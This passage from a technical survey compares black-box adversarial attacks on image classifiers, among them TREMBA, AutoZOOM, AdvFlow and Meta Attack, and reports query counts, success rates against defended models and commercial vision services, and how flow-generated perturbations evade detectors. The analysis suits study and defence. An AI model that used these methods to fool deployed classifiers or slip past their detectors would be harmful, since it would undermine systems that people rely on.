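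A code near the starting point $\mathcal{E}(x)$ probably decodes to a perturbation that would be effective on some similar image, because the encoder maps 49,000 images to different codes and the decoder is trained to turn each one into a perturbation that works. The training loss doesn't directly make nearby codes useful, since for each image it depends only on the perturbation decoded from $\mathcal{E}(x)$ itself.

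Huang and Zhang give a related explanation, arguing that successful perturbations are concentrated in small regions of the pixel space but spread much more widely through the latent space, so random sampling finds them more easily. Their perturbations aimed at "tench" contained patterns like fish scales, and those aimed at bird classes contained something like feathers, whereas a standard white-box attack on the same surrogates produced noise without visible structure. Classifiers with different architectures all have to recognize scales and feathers, so such patterns might transfer better. The images make this plausible, but the query counts are stronger evidence.

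### Results on undefended classifiers

The main test used four ImageNet classifiers as targets, a perturbation bound of 0.03125 (about 8 steps on the 0–255 scale) and a limit of 50,000 queries per image. The table shows mean queries for attacks that try to make the classifier label an image "tench", with success rates in brackets. The means include a penalty for attacks that failed more often than the most successful one.

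| Attack | VGG19 | ResNet34 | DenseNet121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 12,283 (94.9%) | 14,418 (93.9%) | 12,538 (95.7%) | 10,276 (97.8%) |
| Trans-NES | 6,854 (96.3%) | 8,737 (96.0%) | 8,627 (96.6%) | 9,375 (98.0%) |
| AutoZOOM | 40,195 (25.8%) | 39,681 (26.3%) | 37,628 (32.0%) | 39,689 (27.0%) |
| CombOpt | 9,767 (93.8%) | 8,024 (94.9%) | 6,970 (97.4%) | 8,575 (96.9%) |
| Trans-P-RGF | 2,262 (98.1%) | 6,309 (93.6%) | 7,263 (94.7%) | 10,048 (91.6%) |
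| TREMBA | 853 (98.5%) | 1,206 (96.4%) | 1,124 (98.5%) | 1,210 (99.2%) |

Trans-NES starts NES from an adversarial example built on the surrogates. Trans-P-RGF starts the same way and also mixes the surrogates' gradient into its random search directions. CombOpt is a combinatorial search that uses no surrogate.

TREMBA needed 853 to 1,210 queries and Trans-P-RGF 2,262 to 10,048. CombOpt used fewer queries than Trans-P-RGF on DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2. The next most efficient method on each classifier needed between 2.7 times (VGG19) and about 7 times (MobileNetV2) as many queries as TREMBA.

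The surrogates' gradient may have guided the search so well on VGG19 because one of the surrogates, VGG16, has a similar architecture. However, ResNet34 also had a similar surrogate, ResNet18, and Trans-P-RGF did much less well on that target. TREMBA's query count varied much less across targets than Trans-P-RGF's.

Most of the query savings in these targeted attacks seem to come from searching the latent space rather than from a good starting point. Trans-NES, which starts from a perturbation made with the surrogates but searches among pixels, needed 9% to 44% fewer queries than NES, while TREMBA needed 88% to 93% fewer than NES. The comparison isn't exact because Trans-NES and TREMBA start from different perturbations.

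Untargeted attacks needed far fewer queries than targeted ones. TREMBA succeeded on every image with an average of 61 to 183 queries, depending on the classifier. Trans-P-RGF needed 130 to 806 and CombOpt 499 to 569.

The starting point matters more for these attacks. At a looser bound of 0.05, TREMBA averaged only 8 queries on both VGG19 and MobileNetV2. An attack that succeeds at the first attempt uses one query, and any other uses at least 20, assuming it completes a round of search. An average of 8 therefore means that more than 60% of the images were misclassified at the first query, so TREMBA worked as a transfer attack on those images, before any search.

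Huang and Zhang also checked whether using 20 samples per round had favoured their method. In untargeted attacks on DenseNet121, TREMBA's average rose from 150 queries with 10 samples per round to 299 with 50, because the larger rounds used more queries than they saved. Trans-NES and Trans-P-RGF improved with larger rounds, but their best averages, 639 and 427, were still higher than TREMBA's worst.

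Cai and colleagues later ran TREMBA with a limit of 500 queries and let each pixel value change by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale, twice the bound in the original test. Targeted attacks succeeded on 85% to 90.5% of images across three classifiers and took 70 to 100 queries on average. This is far fewer than in the original test, but the looser bound makes the task easier, and the 500-query limit rules out long searches that would have raised the average.

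### Fewer dimensions are not enough

TREMBA searches 1,568 numbers instead of 150,528. The best test of whether this smaller dimension explains the saving in queries is *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018), an earlier attack that also searches the code of a trained decoder. Tu, Ting and colleagues trained an autoencoder to compress images and reconstruct them with as little error as possible, without using a classifier.

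For ImageNet, the autoencoder learned from about 9,000 pictures, and its code had $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ numbers, or 1.15% of the pixel values in a 299 by 299 image. The attacker searches for a code $\delta'$ and adds the decoded result to the picture $x$ to get $x' = x + \mathcal{D}(\delta')$. The decoder learned to output photographs, but the attack uses it to output noise. Tu and colleagues hoped it would help produce faint shapes resembling the target class.

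Their results support searching in fewer dimensions. On ImageNet, the full attack took 13,525 queries on average to first succeed, while the same attack without the decoder, which searched all the pixel values, did not succeed within 200,000. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the images are already small, reducing the dimension cut the number of queries by roughly 35% to 40%.

Tu and colleagues found that the trained decoder saved few queries on ImageNet compared with bilinear resizing, which smoothly enlarges a small noise pattern to the size of the picture. In a test of 50 images, resizing needed 14,229 queries, only 5% more than the decoder. The decoder helped more on CIFAR-10, where it needed 259 queries against 624 for resizing at the same setting. They recommended resizing for testing a classifier in practice because it requires no training.

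In the "tench" attacks, AutoZOOM succeeded on about 26% to 32% of images, while plain NES succeeded on 94% to 98% even though it had to search every pixel value. The conditions may have been unfavourable to AutoZOOM, which looks for a small perturbation instead of working within a fixed bound, and Huang and Zhang had removed its rule for choosing the sample size. Still, AutoZOOM's smaller search space didn't guarantee fewer queries.

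They then shrank AutoZOOM's latent space further, to 8 by 8 by 8, or 512 numbers. In untargeted attacks on the four ImageNet classifiers, the success rate fell from 94–96% to 64–72%, and the average number of queries rose from 3,754–5,184 to 16,134–19,684. Reducing the dimension of Trans-P-RGF's subspace to match TREMBA's also made that attack slower on three of the four classifiers, though on DenseNet121 it reduced the number of queries from 806 to 610. These results suggest that low dimension alone does not explain TREMBA's efficiency.

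These results fit the earlier calculation, in which a small space saves queries only if it holds more than its proportional share of the gradient. Training a decoder to reconstruct photographs does not specifically favor the changes that a classifier is most sensitive to, but TREMBA's training does, at least for the surrogates.

The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the training objective, because the two decoders differ in design as well as in training. Huang and Zhang found their own architecture unsuitable for AutoZOOM and used Tu and colleagues' instead. An exact comparison would train one architecture twice, once to reconstruct images and once to fool surrogates, and run the same search on both. A reconstruction-only code isn't always a poor choice. On one of three MNIST classifiers, AutoZOOM came closest to TREMBA, using 2,645 queries to TREMBA's 1,359.

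An attacker can also use a decoder that wasn't trained to fool a classifier and use the surrogate only during the attack. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) does this with the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It encodes the picture, adjusts the code by following the gradient of a surrogate's loss, and decodes the result into an adversarial image. The autoencoder's weights don't change, and the attacker sends no queries while optimizing the code. The information about what fools a classifier comes from the surrogate's gradient, which AutoZOOM doesn't use.

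### Do the surrogates have to resemble the target?

Huang and Zhang also attacked classifiers that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples to resist them), using surrogates that were adversarially trained too. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate was a Wide ResNet, and the target was a ResNeXt that they had trained with the same method. On ImageNet, both networks came from a single defence that combines adversarial training with layers that filter noise out of the network's internal features. The attacks were untargeted, and the bound was again 0.03125.

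| Attack | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: mean queries | ImageNet: success | ImageNet: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 32.2% | 24,521 | 29.7% | 26,526 |
| P-RGF | 22.4% | 25,818 | 32.5% | 17,926 |
| AutoZOOM | 33.7% | 14,870 | 38.8% | 14,605 |
| TREMBA | 42.7% | 2,528 | 49.6% | 5,985 |
| TREMBA, optimized start | 41.6% | 4,994 | 50.4% | 4,771 |

TREMBA's success rate was 9 to 11 percentage points higher than AutoZOOM's, and it used far fewer queries. AutoZOOM did better than NES here, the reverse of the "tench" results. Huang and Zhang suspected that the smooth perturbations from AutoZOOM's decoder work better against defended classifiers than against ordinary ones.

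The last row of the table shows a variation on the starting point. A generator has to handle any image in a single pass, and against a defended surrogate its first attempt is often weak. So before sending any queries, the attacker improves the code for the particular image by gradient descent on the surrogate, minimizing the same margin loss with the decoder fixed:

$$z_0^* = \arg\min_z \max\Big(F_s\big(x+\epsilon\tanh \mathcal{D}(z)\big)_y - \max_{j \neq y} F_s\big(x+\epsilon\tanh \mathcal{D}(z)\big)_j,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

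Optimizing the starting code against the surrogate takes computation but no queries. It raised the success rate when only a few queries were allowed. With the full budget of 50,000 queries, it helped slightly on ImageNet but nearly doubled the average number of queries on CIFAR-10, from 2,528 to 4,994. A code that works better against the surrogate therefore isn't always a better starting point for attacking the target.

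The results in the table depend heavily on having defended surrogates. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested TREMBA with its original four undefended surrogates on 5,000 ImageNet images, using a stricter bound of 4/255 and a limit of about 4,000 queries. TREMBA succeeded on 89.6% of images against an ordinary ResNet50, but on only 3.6% against an adversarially trained one. Square Attack, a random search that changes square patches of the image and needs neither surrogates nor training, succeeded on 16% with a limit of 1,000 queries.

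Neither the stricter bound nor the number of queries explains most of this failure. Four times as many search rounds raised TREMBA's success rate to 5.2%. Setting the bound to 8/255, almost exactly the bound in Huang and Zhang's test, raised it to 9.5%, compared with 49.6% in their test. The two tests targeted different classifiers, so the gap doesn't measure only the surrogates' effect, but the direction of that effect is clear. A generator trained on undefended classifiers learns perturbations that adversarial training has largely made ineffective.

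When Djilani and colleagues added a defended surrogate to the ensemble, TREMBA's success rate rose by at least two percentage points on each defended target but fell from 89.6% to 67.5% on the ordinary ResNet50. So the attacker benefits from knowing how the target was trained, or at least guessing correctly, before training the generator.

### What the attacker needs before the first query

For untargeted attacks, one generator works for every image. Targeted attacks need a separate generator for each target class, because the class is built into the training loss. Huang and Zhang trained generators for six classes. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 1,000 generators, each trained for 500 epochs. They suggested that one generator could take the target class as an extra input, but left this for later work.

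The requirement also complicates comparisons with other attacks. Cai and colleagues used images that each came with their own target label. They couldn't run TREMBA on those labels, so they used the six classes that already had trained generators. They also kept TREMBA's four surrogates, although their own attack used 20, because retraining every generator on a larger ensemble would have taken a lot of computation and new tuning. In Huang and Zhang's experiments with two, three and four surrogates, TREMBA improved as the ensemble grew, so it might have done better with more than four.

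All the tests so far were closed-set attacks, in which the attacker knows the target's training dataset. The surrogates and targets were trained on the same images and classes, and the generator on images of the same kind. Classifiers that share training data probably share weaknesses, so these tests can't show how well a generator's latent space suits a target trained on other data.

Huang and Zhang also ran an untargeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service with an unknown model and its own set of labels. They allowed up to 500 queries per image and a perturbation bound of 0.05, 60% larger than in the main ImageNet test. TREMBA succeeded on 90% of the images with an average of 8 queries. NES and Trans-NES each succeeded on 70%, with averages of 245 and 114 queries.

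The test used only 10 images. TREMBA succeeded on nine and NES on seven, so the 95% confidence interval for TREMBA's true success rate runs from about 56% to almost 100%. The definition of success was also lenient, because any change to the top label in the service's ranked list counted. In one example, TREMBA changed the top label for an image of a shark to "green".

By the same reasoning as before, an average of 8 queries means that at least six of the nine successful attacks probably worked at the first query, without any search. The test is therefore better evidence of how well the generator's perturbations transfer than of how well the search works. Cai and colleagues later attacked the same service with 100 images and a slightly tighter bound. Their attack uses no trained generator, but computes perturbations from 20 surrogates and uses the queries to adjust each surrogate's weight.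 It succeeded on 91% of the images with an average of 2.9 queries.

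## What does a model of clean images add to the search?

TREMBA depends on surrogates that resemble the target, and an attacker may not have any. Ordinary photographs are much easier to get. NP-Attack uses a decoder trained on them, and Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020) trained a normalizing flow on them in *Black-box Adversarial Example Generation with Normalizing Flows*. They developed the idea further in *AdvFlow* the same year. The flow captures only how the pixels in photographs vary together. Because its training involves no classifier, the attacker has to find out what fools the target from queries.

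### How a normalizing flow works

A normalizing flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns an array $z$ of independent standard normal numbers into an image $x = f(z)$. Each image comes from exactly one $z$, so the probability density of the image follows from the density of $z$ by the change-of-variables formula:

$$p_X(x) = p_Z(z) \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial z} \right|^{-1}$$

The Jacobian matrix $\partial f / \partial z$ gives the rate at which each pixel value changes with each latent number. Its determinant is the factor by which $f$ expands a small volume around $z$. Expansion spreads the same probability over more space, so the formula divides by that factor.

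Take images of only two pixels, measured from their average brightness, and a flow that just multiplies by a matrix:

$$x = A z, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant is $1 - 0.64 = 0.36$. A latent square of area 1 becomes a parallelogram of area 0.36, so the density rises by a factor of about 2.8. At $z = 0$, the density rises from 0.159 to 0.442.

Training adjusts $f$ to make the average log density of the training images as high as possible. For a general network this would be very slow, because the cost of a determinant grows with the cube of the number of pixel values. AdvFlow uses a version of Real NVP, a design that avoids the problem by splitting the numbers into two halves and changing each half with the help of the other:

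$$x_1 = z_1 \odot e^{s_1(z_2)} + t_1(z_2), \qquad x_2 = z_2 \odot e^{s_2(x_1)} + t_2(x_1)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $s_1$, $s_2$, $t_1$ and $t_2$ are ordinary neural networks. To run the layer backwards, one computes $s_2(x_1)$ and $t_2(x_1)$ from the known $x_1$, solves the second equation for $z_2$, and then solves the first for $z_1$. The log of the determinant is the sum of the outputs of $s_1$ and $s_2$. A full flow stacks many such layers and shuffles the entries between one layer and the next.

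Because the network is invertible, $z$ has as many entries as the image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. AdvFlow therefore doesn't reduce the dimension of the search on small images.

### Searching around one image

For each image, the attacker runs the flow backwards to get the image's latent point $z = f^{-1}(x)$ and picks a small random shift $\mu$. The rest is NATTACK with the trained flow in place of the $\tanh$ formula. In each round, the attacker decodes noisy points $z + \mu + \sigma u_i$ into images, trims them to the bound, queries the target and uses the losses to update $\mu$. Both attacks used a noise width of 0.1, 20 samples per round and at most 500 rounds.

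The exact update rule matters little. The earlier workshop version moved $\mu$ to the average of the best few samples in each round instead of using NES. On CIFAR-10, the two rules' success rates differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. The simpler rule used 6% to 9% fewer queries against defended classifiers and 4% more against an undefended one.

Unlike a TREMBA generator, the same flow can be used to attack any target that classifies similar images, including targets trained to resist attacks. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) reports that preparing AdvFlow took about 11 minutes, compared with 1.4 to 19 hours for three attacks that also learn from surrogates or adversarial examples.

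### The shape of the perturbations

*AdvFlow* includes a short lemma about what latent noise does to the pixels. For a small latent change $\delta_z$, the change to the image is

$$\delta = f\big(f^{-1}(x) + \delta_z\big) - x \approx \big(\nabla f^{-1}(x)\big)^{-1} \delta_z = J \delta_z$$

where $J$ is the flow's Jacobian at the image's latent point. The proof takes the first-order Taylor expansion of $f$ and uses the fact that the Jacobian of an inverse function is the inverse of the Jacobian. If the latent noise is normal and independent with width $\sigma$, the pixel noise is also approximately normal, with covariance $\sigma^2 J J^\top$. The lemma describes the perturbation before the attacker trims it to the bound.

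In the two-pixel flow, $J$ is the matrix $A$ everywhere, and

$$A A^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.64 & 1.60 \\ 1.60 & 1.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two latent numbers are independent, but the two pixels have a correlation of $1.60/1.64 = 0.98$. The images this flow models have the same correlation between pixels, since they are $Az$ with standard normal $z$. The noise therefore varies in the same way as the data, but on a smaller scale.

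This changes which perturbations the search finds easily. Suppose the loss has gradient $g$ with respect to the pixels. The average update moves $\mu$ along $-J^\top g$, which moves the pixels along $-J J^\top g$. If the loss depends only on the first pixel, so that $g = (1, 0)$, the second pixel still moves 98% as far as the first, which does no harm. But if the best attack brightens one pixel and darkens the other, the search will be slow, because $A$ scales the latent direction $(1, 1)$ by 1.8 and $(1, -1)$ by only 0.2. The same latent noise therefore produces changes one ninth as large in the direction the attack needs. So a flow should help when the target's gradient varies the way photographs do and hinder the search when it doesn't.

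### Could NATTACK produce the same perturbations?

*AdvFlow* concludes from the lemma that its perturbations have dependent components and NATTACK's have independent ones, so NATTACK can't generate AdvFlow's. On CIFAR-10 this is correct for the noise, because NATTACK's formula acts on each entry of $z$ separately. Its Jacobian is therefore diagonal, and the noise at a pixel of value $x$ is multiplied by $2x(1-x)$.

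AdvFlow's proof that the components of its perturbations are dependent has a small gap. It argues that the flow's Jacobian $J$ isn't diagonal, but a rotation isn't diagonal either, and normal noise with equal variance in every direction stays independent after a rotation. The proof needs $J J^\top$ to be non-diagonal, which is almost certainly true for a flow that has learned anything about neighbouring pixels.

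The larger problem is that the noise is only part of a perturbation. The rest comes from the mean, which NATTACK learns from queries. The mean can take any pattern, including one that brightens a whole region. AdvFlow samples such patterns from the first round, whereas NATTACK has to build them up, but the two methods can still produce the same kind of final image.

On ImageNet, even NATTACK's noise is correlated across pixels, because Li and colleagues enlarged it from a small grid by bilinear interpolation, which sets each new pixel to a weighted average of nearby grid values. A pixel halfway between two grid points gets half of each, so its noise has a correlation of about 0.71 with the noise at either point. *AdvFlow* nevertheless describes NATTACK's ImageNet perturbations as independent pixel-level noise. The two methods actually differ in that interpolation correlates pixels in the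 same way for every image, while a flow's Jacobian depends on the image. In the published examples, AdvFlow's magnified perturbations often follow the outlines of the original image.

### Fewer queries on defended classifiers, more on undefended ones

The main experiments were untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with a perturbation bound of 8/255 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Each dataset had four classifiers, one trained normally and three trained with different forms of adversarial training. The comparison included SimBA, which adds or subtracts one fixed pattern at a time and keeps the change if the true class's probability falls. The table gives success rates and mean query counts.

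| Target | Bandits | NATTACK | SimBA | AdvFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 98.8%, 553 | 100%, 238 | 99.99%, 238 | 99.4%, 949 |
| CIFAR-10, "free" adversarial training | 37.1%, 1,063 | 39.0%, 875 | 35.5%, 463 | 41.2%, 422 |
| CIFAR-10, "fast" adversarial training | 36.6%, 1,066 | 36.9%, 973 | 35.1%, 429 | 40.2%, 437 |
| CIFAR-10, with rotation prediction | 37.7%, 1,085 | 38.0%, 942 | 35.6%, 472 | 40.7%, 425 |
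| SVHN, undefended | 87.8%, 1,751 | 98.8%, 409 | 97.3%, 202 | 90.3%, 1,572 |
| SVHN, "free" adversarial training | 49.6%, 820 | 50.3%, 903 | 46.3%, 365 | 50.8%, 693 |
| SVHN, "fast" adversarial training | 40.4%, 755 | 35.4%, 1,243 | 36.2%, 308 | 41.5%, 526 |
| SVHN, with rotation prediction | 43.5%, 663 | 41.5%, 756 | 39.0%, 320 | 44.2%, 480 |

AdvFlow needed four times as many queries as NATTACK on the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, but about half as many on the three defended ones, where its success rate was also 2 to 3 percentage points higher. A 100-step white-box attack, which has full access to the classifier, succeeded on 46% to 48% of images on the defended classifiers, so AdvFlow closed roughly a quarter to a third of the gap in success rate between NATTACK and the white-box attack.

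SimBA, which uses no trained model, makes the benefit of a clean-image model less clear. It used about as many queries as AdvFlow on defended CIFAR-10 classifiers and far fewer on defended SVHN classifiers, though its success rate was about 5 percentage points lower in each case. SimBA was designed for the $\ell_2$ norm, and it may stop before using its full allowance on small images.

The averages in the table cover only the images on which all four attacks succeeded, which are the easier ones. Over all the images on which AdvFlow succeeded, it averaged 881 to 964 queries on the defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, about twice the figures in the table. The workshop version averaged each attack's queries over its own successes, and the flow still did well, with 822 to 905 queries against 1,426 to 1,470 for Bandits. NES averaged only 629 queries on one defended classifier, but it succeeded on 23%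 of images there, compared with 41% for the flow.

The query counts are also coarse because the team checked AdvFlow and NATTACK for success only every 200 queries. Neither could record a count below 200. AdvFlow's median was exactly 200 on all six defended classifiers, so it had succeeded on at least half of the shared images by the first check.

*Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, using AdvFlow as a baseline for an attack that fits a flow to perturbations instead of clean images. In untargeted attacks on four undefended classifiers, AdvFlow averaged 841 to 1,079 queries and NATTACK 676 to 902. On an adversarially trained classifier, AdvFlow succeeded on 36.8% of images with 2,386 queries, compared with 26.1% and 4,754 for NATTACK. SignHunter, which has no learned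 prior, did much better than either, with 58.1% and 986 queries. It guesses the sign of the gradient by flipping the signs of large blocks of pixels, then smaller ones.

Feng and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, which the AdvFlow team had left out. AdvFlow needed 908 to 1,144 queries to make four undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers label images as "airplane", while NATTACK needed 1,569 to 3,233, so the flow's disadvantage on undefended classifiers doesn't extend to every kind of attack. On a commercial image-tagging service, with a limit of 500 queries, AdvFlow succeeded on 7 of 20 images, NATTACK on 10 and SimBA on 14.

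AdvFlow performs poorly under a very tight query limit. It starts at the clean image with no information about which direction leads to an error, and 100 queries allow only five rounds of 20 samples. In tests by Song and colleagues (2026) with a 100-query limit, AdvFlow succeeded on 18.6% of images against a ResNet-50 and on 3% to 8% against five newer undefended architectures.

### Does the training help?

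Flows for large images took a lot of computation to run in 2020, so the team adapted the attack for ImageNet by training a flow on images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The attacker shrinks the image, perturbs the small version through the flow, enlarges the difference by bilinear interpolation and adds it to the original. This adaptation reduces the dimension to 12,288 and also makes the noise smooth.

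AdvFlow had its largest advantage against a defended ResNet-50. It succeeded on 57.2% of images and averaged 382 queries on the shared ones, compared with 50.8% and 915 queries for Bandits, 47.6% and 970 for SimBA, and 34.0% and 2,171 for NATTACK. However, the attacks could use perturbations of up to 8/255, while the defence had trained the classifier to resist only those up to 4/255.

The team also tried a flow with random weights, which has the architecture but no knowledge of photographs. They ran this version on three undefended ImageNet classifiers:

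| Target | NATTACK | AdvFlow, trained | AdvFlow, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 95.1%, 745 | 87.5%, 1,516 | 97.8%, 375 |
| VGG16 | 99.6%, 418 | 97.5%, 1,239 | 99.4%, 300 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.5%, 673 | 95.6%, 1,501 | 98.4%, 371 |

On undefended classifiers, training the flow on clean images made the attack need more queries. The untrained flow needed about a quarter as many as the trained one, and fewer than NATTACK. The two flows' results come from separate comparisons with slightly different sets of shared images, but NATTACK's average query count differed by only 6% to 11% between the two comparisons, far too little to explain a fourfold gap.

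The two-pixel example suggests why. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph nearly match, so photographs vary little in most directions, and a trained flow shrinks latent noise in those directions. Undefended classifiers are often sensitive to noise in those same directions, which forms fine patterns unlike those in photographs. For instance, Huang and Zhang's white-box attack on ordinary surrogates produced noise without visible structure. AdvFlow explains the results on defended classifiers similarly. It argues that adversarially trained classifiers rely on higher-level features, which image-shaped perturbations disturb more effectively.

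That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the team did not test the untrained flow against defended classifiers. Some of the advantage on those classifiers could come from the architecture or, on ImageNet, from the enlarged, smooth noise, which Huang and Zhang also suspected works better against them.

Flows have improved a great deal. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, interest in them declined around 2021 to 2022 and revived in 2025. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) produced much better ImageNet pictures at 128 by 128 pixels. *STARFlow* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reached high resolutions with quality close to that of diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in steps. An attacker could now use a flow without shrinking the picture so much. It is doubtful that this would save queries against undefended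 targets, because the better model of photographs performed worse as an attack on them. Some newer attacks search inside a diffusion model instead, including the one in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

### Which photographs does the flow need?

In the main experiments, the flow and the target were trained on the same images, which an outside attacker might not have. To test whether this mattered, the team trained a flow on 9,000 of the CIFAR-10 test images and attacked the other 1,000. Success rates changed by less than one percentage point. The mean number of queries stayed within about 4% on three of the four classifiers and rose by 16% on the fourth, from 964 to 1,115.

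They also trained a flow on CIFAR-100, which has photographs of the same size but different classes, and used it to attack CIFAR-10 classifiers. The attack's success rate fell by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points. Attacking the undefended classifier took 1,198 queries instead of 950, and attacking the defended ones took 3% to 6% more queries.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, give a good reason to expect this. They found that each layer of a Real NVP flow does well when it can predict one set of pixels from another, which it mostly does by copying the colours of neighbouring pixels. A flow trained on pictures of clothing could predict the hidden pixels of handwritten digits just as accurately. Such general knowledge carries over to new classes, so the attacker doesn't need the target's own data. The CIFAR-100 test is mild,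 however, since both datasets contain small colour photographs of everyday things.

### Harder to detect

AdvFlow's original purpose was to produce adversarial images that a detector would miss. Many detectors assume that adversarial examples come from a different distribution than clean images, and the AdvFlow paper tests three of them on a ResNet-34 classifier. All three use features from inside the classifier. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features lie from those typical of the nearest class, and Res-Flow does the same with a flow in place of a normal distribution. LID estimates how many dimensions the data around the image occupy.

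The team trained each detector on a tenth of the images to distinguish adversarial images from clean and slightly noisy ones, then tested it on the rest. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Dataset and detector | NATTACK | AdvFlow, untrained | AdvFlow, trained |
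|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LID | 78.69% | 84.39% | 57.59% |
| CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | 97.95% | 99.50% | 66.85% |
| CIFAR-10, Res-Flow | 97.90% | 99.40% | 67.03% |
| SVHN, LID | 57.70% | 58.92% | 61.11% |
| SVHN, Mahalanobis | 73.17% | 74.67% | 64.72% |
| SVHN, Res-Flow | 69.70% | 74.86% | 64.68% |

On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector detected NATTACK's images almost perfectly but AdvFlow's only somewhat better than chance. The untrained flow's images were even easier to detect than NATTACK's, so the concealment comes from training on clean images and not from the architecture, which the query results had left unresolved.

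The effect is much weaker on SVHN. NATTACK was already hard to detect there, and the LID detector did slightly better against the trained AdvFlow than against NATTACK.

*AdvFlow* goes further and argues that its adversarial images come from nearly the same distribution as clean data, partly because they stay close to the originals in the flow's latent space. This closeness is weak evidence because the attack searches near the original's latent point. A flow's density is also an unreliable test of whether an image belongs to a dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow on ImageNet, and it assigned higher density to photographs of house numbers than to ImageNet's own pictures.

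## Can a network learn to predict an unseen classifier's gradient?

Meta Attack, by Du and colleagues, learns from several known classifiers, as TREMBA does. But its network predicts gradients, and the attacker adjusts the network itself to fit the target during the attack, using a few derivatives measured with queries. If classifiers respond to the same image in broadly similar ways, each new target should need only a small adjustment.

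### Training for fast adaptation

Meta-learning means training a network on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Du and colleagues used a meta-learning algorithm called Reptile, which Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) introduced in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*. Reptile looks for good starting weights $\phi$. It picks a task, trains a copy of the network on that task for $k$ steps to get weights $\tilde{\phi}$, and moves the starting weights a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards them:

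$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \lambda(\tilde{\phi} - \phi)$$

Then it repeats the process with another task.

Nichol and colleagues illustrated the idea with sine waves of random height and phase, treating each wave as a task. A network trained on all the waves together learns to output zero everywhere, because the waves average to zero. A network trained with Reptile also outputs roughly zero at first, but after 32 training steps on ten points from a new wave, it closely matches the whole curve.

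The number of steps $k$ matters a great deal. With $k = 1$ and a learning rate $\alpha$, the difference $\tilde{\phi} - \phi$ is just $-\alpha$ times the gradient of the task's loss. Averaged over tasks, Reptile is then ordinary joint training, which minimizes the average loss. With $k = 2$, the copy follows two gradients, computed on two batches of examples from the same task. Their sum is approximately

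$$g_1 + g_2 \approx \bar{g}_1 + \bar{g}_2 - \alpha \bar{H}_2\, \bar{g}_1$$

where $\bar{g}_1$ and $\bar{g}_2$ are the two batches' gradients at the starting weights and $\bar{H}_2$ is the matrix of second derivatives for the second batch. The last term appears because the first step has already moved the weights by the time the copy computes the second gradient. On average, $\bar{H}_2\, \bar{g}_1$ is the gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}\, \bar{g}_1 \cdot \bar{g}_2$, so the update pushes the two batches' gradients to point in similar directions. When they do, a step that reduces the error on one batch also reduces it on the other, which is what a network needs if it is to learn from a few examples.

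OpenAI's *Reptile* (2018), a post announcing the algorithm, notes that joint training can produce useful starting weights in some cases, but teaches very little if a network can't do a new task at all without examples. Predicting gradients is probably one of the favourable cases, since a network can make a reasonable guess about a new classifier from what earlier ones had in common.

### How Meta Attack works

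In Meta Attack, each task consists of a few images paired with one classifier's gradients. Du and colleagues computed the gradient of the margin loss with respect to every pixel, then trained a network to produce that gradient from the image alone. The network is shaped like an autoencoder, with four layers that compress the image and four that expand the result back to full size.

For CIFAR-10, the surrogates were VGG13, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, and the target was ResNet18. For tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 64 by 64 pixel photographs, the surrogates were VGG13, VGG16 and ResNet18, and the targets were VGG19 and ResNet34, which are larger networks from the same families.

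The training algorithm in the paper takes one inner step per task, $\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$, where $\theta$ are the network's weights and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is its prediction error on task $i$. Substituting this into Reptile's update for $n$ tasks gives

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\lambda\alpha}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$$

The printed algorithm takes only one inner step, so it does joint training on all the surrogates, with a learning rate of $\lambda\alpha$, rather than meta-learning. The accompanying text allows more than one inner step, so the experiments may have used meta-learning.

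During an attack, the attacker repeats these steps:

1. On every $m$-th iteration, take the $q$ pixel values with the largest gradients on the previous iteration, measure their derivatives by ZOO's finite differences, and fine-tune the network on the results.
2. Use the network to predict the gradient at the current image.
3. Change only the $q$ pixel values with the largest predicted gradients.
4. Query the target with the new image, and stop if it is adversarial.

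On iterations without a measurement, the attacker needs only the query in step 4. Du and colleagues measured every fifth iteration on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and every third on tiny-ImageNet. They used $q = 128$ for MNIST and $q = 500$ for the other two.

This scheme gives the network feedback only about pixel values it has ranked highly. If it wrongly predicts a small gradient somewhere, no measurement directly corrects that prediction. Fine-tuning can still help indirectly, because the convolutional layers apply the same weights across the whole image.

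### Where the queries go

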